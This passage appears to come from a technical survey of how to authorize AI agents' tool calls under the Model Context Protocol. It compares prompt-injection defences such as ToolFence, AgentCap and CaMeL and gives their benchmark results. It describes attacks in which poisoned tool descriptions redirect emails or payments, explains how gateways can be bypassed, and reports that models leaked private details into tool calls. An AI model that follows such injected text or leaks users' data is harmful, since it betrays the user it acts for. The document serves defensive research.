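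The working group hasn't settled whether tool lists should state scopes. In June 2026, a Model Context Protocol charter listed the group as active but without an approved charter of its own. The group's subjects were how servers advertise scopes for each tool, how servers request missing scopes, and how clients accumulate scopes. The July specification covers the last subject with an instruction for clients to keep their earlier scopes.

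The Model Context Protocol project later archived its separate channels for discussing authorization and moved the work into one interest group. In the group's charter, "whether and how" servers should advertise scopes for individual tools is still a matter for discussion. The group can give feedback on proposals, but the project's maintainers decide whether to accept them.

### A policy query that the server helps to write

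A general policy service can't interpret a tool's arguments. One mail server may call the recipient "to" and another "address", but a gateway in front of both needs to send the policy service the same kind of query. Tulshibagwale and Olivier propose putting the translation from arguments to query in the tool's definition.

A tool that supports the proposal has a marker called coaz, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZen", and a mapping inside its input schema. The mapping contains short expressions that select values from the call's arguments and the decoded access token. For example, for a tool called get_customer, the customer number in the arguments becomes the resource. The token supplies the user's identifier for the subject and the agent's identifier for the context. If the mapping doesn't specify an action, the enforcement point uses the tool's name as the action.

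One call may need more than one decision. A tool that copies a file needs permission to read the original and to write at the destination, so its mapping produces two queries, and the enforcement point runs the tool only if the service permits both. A mapping can also contain conditions. For example, it can label a bank transfer of more than 10,000 as "high" sensitivity, and a policy could then refuse the transfer or restrict it to certain staff.

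The enforcement point must not run the tool if the service returns a deny decision, if the service can't be reached, or if the mapping fails to produce a valid query.

The MCP server supplies the mapping, which works well when the mail company is protecting its own server. The company best understands its tools' arguments, and a dishonest server operator could ignore the policy service anyway. This is riskier when a company uses a gateway to control other people's servers, because a supplier helps write the query used to decide whether its own tool may run. If the mapping left out an email's recipient, the policy service could approve the email without checking where it was going.

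The draft recommends that gateways check whether the mapping is well formed and refers only to arguments that exist. A mapping that omits the recipient could pass both checks. The identity rules offer better protection, because the enforcement point must validate the token itself and the mapping must take at least one part of the subject from that token.

A supplier can also avoid the query by leaving out the coaz marker. Tulshibagwale and Olivier acknowledge that if no component on the call's path uses the mapping, only other controls such as OAuth scopes remain. What the supplier of an untrusted server advertises can therefore affect whether and how permission is checked.

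A gateway's operator could prevent this by allowing only tools whose mappings they have reviewed. The gateway could store each approved mapping and use it for every call, whatever the server later sends. Because the mapping is part of the schema, a client that pins the whole definition would also detect any change to the mapping.

In the get_customer example, the model supplies a case number to show which support case it is working on, and the mapping passes that number to the policy service as context. An agent that follows a hostile instruction might supply a real but unrelated number, so the service should use its own records to confirm that the user is working on that case and that the case concerns the requested customer.

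The proposal was a first draft in February 2026 and was still marked as one in a copy from 31 May. Parts of it need more work. It requires a context field, but its first sample mapping omits that field, so an enforcement point that followed the rules would refuse to run the tool. It also has no standard result for asking the user for consent. The two authors work for SGNL and Cerbos, which sell authorization products and could gain customers if more developers sent such decisions to a policy service. However, the underlying AuthZEN standard has already been ratified, and a gateway developer could use it with mappings written by the gateway's operator.

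### What each enforcement point can see

The choice of enforcement point determines which facts are available for the decision. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put one and find a recurring trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the mailbox is harder to avoid but has less information about why the agent is calling. Applied to the invoice email, their comparison looks like this:

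| Where the check runs | What it can see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | The tool's name, schema and arguments | Calls made by another route avoid it |
| Software that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps and work passed to helper agents | It is tied to one agent framework |
| Wrapper around a tool | The tool and its arguments | It can't see hidden side effects |
| Gateway or MCP server | The token, the tool and what the tool acts on | It may lack the user's request and the text that prompted the call |
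| Sandbox or operating system | Files, processes and network connections | It can't tell whether the user authorized an email |
| The mailbox service itself | The requested operation and the credential | It often sees only who holds the credential |

The first two checks usually run in the host, which can compare the accountant's address with the user's request and prompt the user about any difference. But the mail company can't rely on these checks, because its customers use different hosts and anyone with a stolen token can write their own client.

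A company has to consider gateways separately from MCP servers, although Surapani and colleagues group them together. The company can run its own gateway and apply the same rule about recipients to every supplier, including those it doesn't fully trust. But an employee's client can bypass the gateway if it can reach the mail server directly. The company can prevent this by having the mail server accept only credentials that the gateway holds.

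A check in the mail server applies to every customer's client, as long as the server runs it on all its interfaces, which Google's database product did not do. The server can also use information the gateway lacks, such as whether the mailbox belongs to the user. But the company has to trust the supplier to check properly, which makes little sense for the converter.

The large cloud providers already offer some of these controls. Surapani and colleagues report that AWS can restrict an agent to certain groups of actions, while Google can attach separate credentials to individual tools. Microsoft's Azure can limit an agent's access based on its role. These controls can confirm that an agent is allowed to use a service, but they don't record which user's task justified a particular call. The service may receive only the agent's identity.

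The survey therefore recommends several layers of checks. A guard near the model can remove clearly irrelevant calls, a gateway can apply company rules, and the final service can confirm the operation.

More layers also add delay and rules to maintain. Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the checks to the risk. A narrow token and a log may be enough for reading harmless data. The server or gateway would check medium-risk calls, and a person would need to give new approval for an external message, payment or deletion. For the invoice email, a useful prompt would show the recipient and attachment and let the user edit the call or give one-time approval. Reserving such prompts for risky calls also limits approval fatigue.

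### Headers that must match the message

A gateway can check a call only if it can identify the tool the call would run. Before July 2026, MCP requests carried this information only in the message body, and Model Context Protocol's *2243 http standardization* explains that ordinary network equipment had to read the whole body to find it. MCP requests sent over HTTP now repeat some of this information in headers, the short labelled lines before the body.

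Every request carries an Mcp-Method header, which is set to tools/call for a tool call. Tool calls also carry an Mcp-Name header with the tool's name. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a gateway can use these headers to apply rules without reading the request body. For instance, it could block every send_mail call from agents that only have permission to read. The gateway still has to decrypt the connection before it can read the headers.

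The copies create a new risk because a gateway might approve the tool named in the header while the server runs the one named in the body. If the header named read_mail and the body named send_mail, a gateway that read only headers would let the email through. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires any server that reads the body to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ.

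Servers that use older versions of MCP don't have to make this comparison. The specification recommends that gateways that base their rules on the copied headers also read the version header and reject requests with an older version or none. This also blocks legitimate clients that haven't upgraded. A gateway that must support them can read the body instead, which takes some processing time but uses the same information as the server.

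A server's author can also mark individual arguments for clients to copy into headers. The mail company could do this with the recipient if send_mail accepted one address as plain text, but not if it accepted a list, because MCP allows only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values in these headers. To check every recipient in a list, a gateway would have to read the body. The server's author chooses which arguments to mark, so a company can't count on a supplier to expose the ones it needs to check.

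### The NSA's advice

The NSA advises caution with run-time tool discovery unless an organization combines it with "origin verification or authorization checks". This advice is too weak, because the "or" lets an organization verify a tool's origin and skip the authorization check. Verifying the origin can confirm that the mail company supplied send_mail, but not that this user's agent is allowed to send anything. An organization needs the authorization check for any tool that acts on private data, even if it has verified the tool's origin.

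Other parts of the NSA's guidance come closer to a check on each call. The guidance recommends validating the inputs to every tool call against a defined schema, expected ranges and the context in which the tool will use them. It also recommends blocking or restricting arguments from being forwarded when their source is unclear. For the office agent, a mail server might reject a malformed address, while the host might block an address that came from a stranger's email rather than from the user.

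The agency recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. A weather tool could work in a zone for public data, while access to health records would require explicit controls. The agency also advises organizations to limit each server process to the files and networks it needs, and to filter outgoing connections. These limits could contain some of the damage if a permission check failed, but they wouldn't stop the mail server from sending an invoice to the wrong person, because the server has to be able to send mail.

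The NSA recommends logging every invocation with its exact parameters and the identities involved, so that after an incident an investigator can see what the agent asked for. It also warns that security proxies designed for MCP were still limited in May 2026 and should be used with caution around sensitive data. The July headers make such proxies easier to build but don't supply the rules a proxy should enforce.

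### A permitted tool with harmful arguments

Even if all these components work correctly, checking only the tool's name can't stop the converter's poisoned description from redirecting the hotel invoice once the user has granted permission to send mail.

A policy that checks the recipient can do better. If the company allows mail only to colleagues and known suppliers, the policy will block mail to an unknown address. But employees need to write to new customers, and a list strict enough to stop every attacker would block some of them. The converter's operator may also be on the list, since the company already buys a service from it.

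Two permitted calls can also cause harm together, as when the agent reads private mail and then includes it in a request to the converter. Surapani and colleagues therefore want enforcement points to check what the agent has already read before letting it send anything. Even careful records of earlier calls are not enough in some cases, because an agent can combine facts from a calendar, a location service and a contact list to infer something that none of the three disclosed.

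The invoice email is simpler because the wrong address is visible in the call's arguments. To refuse the call reliably, the enforcement point would also need a trustworthy record that the user had asked for the invoice to go to the accountant.

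## Can permission come from the user's task instead of the tool list?

When the user asks the office agent to email the hotel invoice to the accountant, the request names the action, the document and the recipient. Several research systems turn a request like this into permissions before the agent reads anything outsiders have written. A supplier's description may then influence which call the model proposes, but it can't make the call permitted. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) applies this idea directly to tool lists.

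### Two versions of the tool list

With ToolFence, the host keeps two versions of the tool list. The agent sees a catalogue that may contain suppliers' descriptions word for word. Every call must pass through a trusted controller, which holds a separate manifest of reviewed tool identities and schemas. The manifest also records each tool's type of effect, such as reading data or moving money, and its sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient.

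Before the agent starts work, a separate language model compiles the user's request into a plan. This compiler reads only the request and the manifest. Suppose the currency converter's description contains the hostile passage about outgoing mail. The agent reads the passage in the catalogue and may propose sending the invoice to the converter's operator. But the compiler never read it, so the plan still names the accountant as the recipient. If the operator adds a file-reading tool, the agent may see it, but the compiler can't permit it because it isn't in the manifest.

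Each permission in the plan covers one tool and one kind of effect, and normally limits how many times the agent may use it. It also sets a rule for each argument:

| Rule | What the argument may contain | Example in the invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The exact value in the user's request, or in a trusted record the host saved beforehand | The accountant's address, from the company's contact list |
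| Derived | A value that a named tool returned during this session | The invoice, from read_mail |
| Free | Anything the model chooses | The wording of the message |

Li, Cao and Xiao call each permission a capability, but the agent never holds it. The controller stores it and checks every proposed call with an ordinary program that contains no language model. A call that changes something runs only if all four parts of this condition are true:

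permitted = right stage of the task AND right tool and effect AND arguments obey their rules AND uses left > 0

The paper describes this check as a guarded coloured Petri net, a mathematical model in which a step can happen only when the required tokens are in place. A tool's output can supply evidence, such as the invoice, but only the trusted set-up or an approved review can add a permission.

### A payment to the wrong recipient

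In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay. The compiler permits one use of send_money, with the amount and recipient fixed. Hostile text in a tool's output then leads the model to propose paying Mallory. The controller would treat these three calls, in order, as follows:

| Proposed call | Tool | Amount | Recipient | Uses left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Mallory $100 | Matches | Matches | Differs | 1 | Refused |
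| Pay BillPay $100 | Matches | Matches | Matches | 1 | Runs |
| Pay BillPay $100 again | Matches | Matches | Matches | 0 | Refused |

A check on the tool's name alone would have allowed all three.

The protection depends on the source the user names. If the user asks the agent to pay whoever a particular bill specifies, the rule for the recipient becomes "derived", so the controller refuses an account number that appears only in some other document. But if the attacker wrote the bill, the attacker's account number satisfies the rule.

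### When the plan leaves out a step

The compiler can't predict every permission a task will need. A user might ask the agent to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive, and the agent may find that it has to search the drive first. If the plan doesn't permit searching, the controller refuses the call and records it as a proposal. A second isolated model, the judge, then decides whether the user's request justifies the missing permission.

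The judge is instructed to consider the kind of permission and where each argument must come from. For a payment, the judge can require that the recipient come from the user without itself seeing the account number. It must refuse any permission that would let the agent make up a sensitive value. After approval, the agent must propose the call again, and the controller checks it like any other. ToolFence also saves the approved pattern, without its values, so later sessions need fewer reviews.

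This review makes the decision depend on a language model again. Li, Cao and Xiao acknowledge that an attacker can spread instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and that the judge may then approve too broad a permission.

### Results on four benchmarks

The researchers tested ToolFence with four models and four collections of attacks. AgentDojo hides hostile text in the data that an agent reads during everyday tasks, such as banking and travel. Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds false memories from earlier sessions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps. MCPTox puts it in tool descriptions. The researchers used 150 MCPTox cases, about a tenth of the original benchmark. The table gives attack success rates without ToolFence and with it:

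| Model | AgentDojo | ASB | AgentLAB | MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 40.2% → 4.2% | 76.3% → 29.4% | 38.1% → 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 45.4% → 5.1% | 82.1% → 38.3% | 42.3% → 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.3% → 0% | 42.1% → 4.5% | 78.4% → 20.1% | 40.3% → 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.4% → 0% | 52.2% → 7.4% | Not completed | 48.1% → 10.1% |

Success on tasks without an attack fell by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, it fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

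The MCPTox results are the most relevant to tool lists. With Qwen3-max, roughly nine of the 150 attacks still succeeded. A tool description that can't create a permission may still affect a free argument, or lead the agent to request a permission that the judge wrongly approves. The paper's failure analysis focuses on AgentLAB, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

Much of the protection comes from checking arguments. Removing the argument rules from ToolFence raised the attack success rate on ASB with Llama from 5.1% to 24.0%. Using a language model to judge every call, without a compiled plan, gave a rate of 7.0% and took twice as long as the full system.

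In another test, the controller received 285 unauthorized proposals. Checking only the tool let through 254 of them, while the full set of checks let through five. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence could confirm that the user had named the account, but not that it belonged to the landlord. The test exaggerates the value of checking the stage and the number of uses, because 226 of the proposals broke one of those two rules, and the researchers had deliberately added such cases.

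ToolFence is also fairly fast. In 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, runs averaged 6.31 seconds with no defence and 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, or 1.63 times as long. CaMeL, a 2025 design in which a model plans the whole task as a program, averaged 81.7 seconds, or 12.95 times as long as with no defence.

### What zero successes can establish

For their AgentDojo trials, Li, Cao and Xiao list 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, and six styles of attack. Running every combination once would take 3,774 trials per model, but they don't give the total number of trials.

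If an attack really succeeds with probability p, then n independent trials will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the highest success rate that zero successes leave plausible at 95% confidence. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial:

| What counts as one trial | Number | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination of task, goal and style | 3,774 | 0.08% |
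| Each pair of task and goal | 629 | 0.5% |
| Each pair that changes only the arguments of a needed tool | 85 | 3.5% |
| Each attacker's goal | 27 | 10.5% |

The first row is too optimistic because the 3,774 combinations reuse the same 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. If the outcome depended only on the attacker's goal, the experiment would amount to 27 trials. The attacks also succeeded only 21.2% of the time against the undefended model, so a defense would have needed to stop only about 800 of the 3,774.

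These limits hold only for the kind of attack tested. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious text, on 389 cases with GPT-4o-mini. No standard attack succeeded, which by the same formula would suggest a true success rate below 0.8%. They then used software to rewrite the attacks according to which ones worked, and 28.0% succeeded.

ToolFence checks calls rather than wording, so it may not fail in the same way. But its AgentDojo test used fixed styles of attack. The AgentLAB attacks were refined over many rounds, but against a different model rather than ToolFence. The zero result is good evidence that ToolFence stops the published attacks, but weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies it.

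### Permission from a policy, a host or a program

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) relies less on the user's request. Whoever deploys the agent writes a policy in advance that states what each tool is for and which arguments are sensitive. In the paper's banking policy, an agent must check the balance before sending money, and each permission lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. AgentCap issues a signed token for an approved call, which a gateway checks before passing the call to the MCP server. AgentCap uses the user's request as evidence for the call's arguments. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap refuses the payment.

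In 949 AgentDojo cases, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. In 1,054 cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. The success rate on clean tasks dropped by 3.1 to 11.7 points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once. They attribute some of the remaining successful attacks to gaps in their own policies, such as sensitive arguments they had not marked.

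*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) draws the most explicit distinction between listing a tool and permitting its use. The paper describes Agentao, software for running agents on a user's own machine. Registering a tool lets the model see it and propose calls to it. A permission engine then allows each call, refuses it or asks the user, depending on the tool, its arguments and the state of the session. The host can shorten the list of tools, but the engine enforces its rules whatever the list contains.

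Two details weaken this separation. In Agentao's published decision procedure, a call runs if no rule matches it and the tool isn't marked as needing confirmation. If a host copied that mark from a supplier's hints, listing a tool would come close to permitting it. In the paper's customer-support example, the agent may send a reply if a confidence value is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that value as an argument. Jin and colleagues present three illustrative cases and state that they have no quantitative evaluation.

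CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also bases permission on the user's request, but does so differently. As Ma and colleagues summarize it, a privileged model reads only the request and writes a program for the task. A second model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. The system tracks where each value came from and applies security policies before each call. A hostile email might change a value the program handles, but it can't add a step to the program.

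The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, therefore added the output format to every tool description. The paper defends this as modest, one-time documentation work rather than a design flaw. But the privileged model then depends on tool descriptions, and a malicious description could reach the model unless someone has reviewed the text. This may be why, in ToolFence's tests with Qwen3-max, CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack but let through 12.3% of the MCPTox attacks.

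| System | Source of authority | Check on arguments | Measured cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | The user's request, compiled against a reviewed manifest | Exact value or named source | 1.63 times the running time; 0.8 to 4.3 points of clean-task success | Its designers' tests on four benchmarks |
| AgentCap | The deployer's policy, with the request as evidence | Sensitive values need trusted support | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check; 3.1 to 11.7 points | Its designers' single runs on two benchmarks |
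| Agentao | The host's rules and modes | Any rule the host writes | Not measured | Three illustrative cases |
| CaMeL | A program that a model writes from the request, plus policies | Origin of each value | 12.95 times the running time in ToolFence's test; 25 to 51 points in AutoDojo | Several tests by outsiders |

AgentCap's checks are quick because they need no language model, but somebody has to write the policy first.

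### What outsiders found

ToolFence and AgentCap appeared only in November 2026, and the independent tests cover older designs. In tests of CaMeL, few attacks succeeded, but the agent failed many ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues found attack success rates of at most 1.8% across five models, even with adapted attacks. But success on tasks without attacks fell from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and by 25 to 40 percentage points with the other four models. In a smaller test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks.

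*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases in which the attacker changes a detail of an action that the task already requires. In one, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute and says that the order record determines the refund. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. On average across five models, the CaMeL defense reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 1.3%, but success on tasks without an attack fell from 95.3% to 13.3%. The low attack rate overstates CaMeL's protection, because an agent that rarely finishes a task gives an attacker few actions to tamper with.

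Estimates of CaMeL's overhead also vary. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for a typical AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. ToolFence's test gave a much larger multiple, 12.95, but it measured time and used another model.

Progent, another 2025 design, is closer to ToolFence because it uses a language model to write rules for tool calls from the user's request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adapted ones succeeded against Progent. But the adapted attacks all followed one handwritten template. The automatically rewritten attacks that Ma and colleagues used on AgentDojo succeeded at most 7.7% of the time.

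Progent did far worse when the tool stayed the same. In Zhang and colleagues' cases, 15.4% of attacks succeeded with Progent, against 17.0% with no defence. The researchers examined 116 harmful calls that two of the models had proposed, and Progent had blocked only eight. They suggest accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. ToolFence's derived rule works similarly and should refuse the buyer's figure if the compiler names the order record as the source. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ToolFence.

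A design may also lose its protection when somebody adapts it to a new setting. *INFUSE* (2026) rebuilt the main ideas of CaMeL and Progent for command-line agents and measured no security improvement from either. The paper limits this conclusion to its own versions of the two designs.

### Who reviews the definitions

All four systems need accurate information about tools. ToolFence's manifest is supposed to contain reviewed definitions, but in the published implementation a language model uses descriptions owned by the controller to sort the tools by effect and mark their sensitive arguments. If a company copied those descriptions from suppliers without reading them, hostile text could reach the model, which might then mark a payment's recipient as free instead of sensitive.

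People make mistakes when writing these policies too. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for contradictions, and it found that the customer-service policy made a deletion tool impossible to use. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies from the tool schemas and the benchmark's own task descriptions. They fixed the policies before running the tests, which is good practice, but a company won't have a list of everything its employees will ask for.

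Free arguments, such as the text of an email, are difficult to control even with a perfect manifest, because the model has to write them itself. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five model configurations an ordinary task, an invented customer's profile and, in most cases, a note claiming that the tool call had to include private details. The models included private details in the call in 60 of 120 sessions. Even with the strictest written privacy policy, they did so in 26.7% of sessions. ToolFence could confirm that the invoice email goes to the accountant, but a free message field could still contain facts from the mailbox that the accountant has no reason to see.

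### Requests that a model misreads

Even a compiler isolated from every attacker can misinterpret the user. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured how well a model turns written access policies into code, a related task. With one attempt and no special structure, the model got wrong 62.5% of the policies that should deny access. It also tended to broaden permissions, for example by turning "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.

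Those error rates may not carry over to ToolFence, because its compiler fills in a fixed structure and its controller checks that the words the compiler cites occur in the request. But the check doesn't catch misinterpretations of those words. If a user asks the agent to send the invoice to "Maria in accounts" and the compiler permits mail to anyone in accounts, the controller will enforce that overly broad permission.

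Vague requests give the compiler less information. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request specified every detail, and 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases.

### Tasks that need more permission midway

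ToolFence's review of missing permissions is essential to its usefulness. On ASB with Llama, agents under attack completed 44.3% of their tasks with the full system. Without the review they completed 35.8%, less than the 40.1% they completed with no defence.

Other designs perform much worse on open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's clean-task success from 46.7% to 6.7%, although the same model's drop on AgentDojo was only 3.5 points. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies, but they cite an earlier study in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

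*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a looser kind of plan. Its system, SARA, uses the request to set an upper limit on what the agent may affect, without listing the calls in advance. Information the agent finds during the task can fill in details, such as an order number, but can't raise the limit. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), the permissions change when the user gives new instructions during a task. That system depends on rules a developer wrote for the type of task, so it doesn't help with types of task that nobody anticipated.

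Neither approach easily handles a request such as "do everything on my to-do list". If the limit allows only reading, the agent can't do the tasks. If it allows any task on the list, anyone who can add an item can give the agent new authority. The agent could ask the user before each step that changes something, but the user would face the frequent prompts that ToolFence was designed to avoid.
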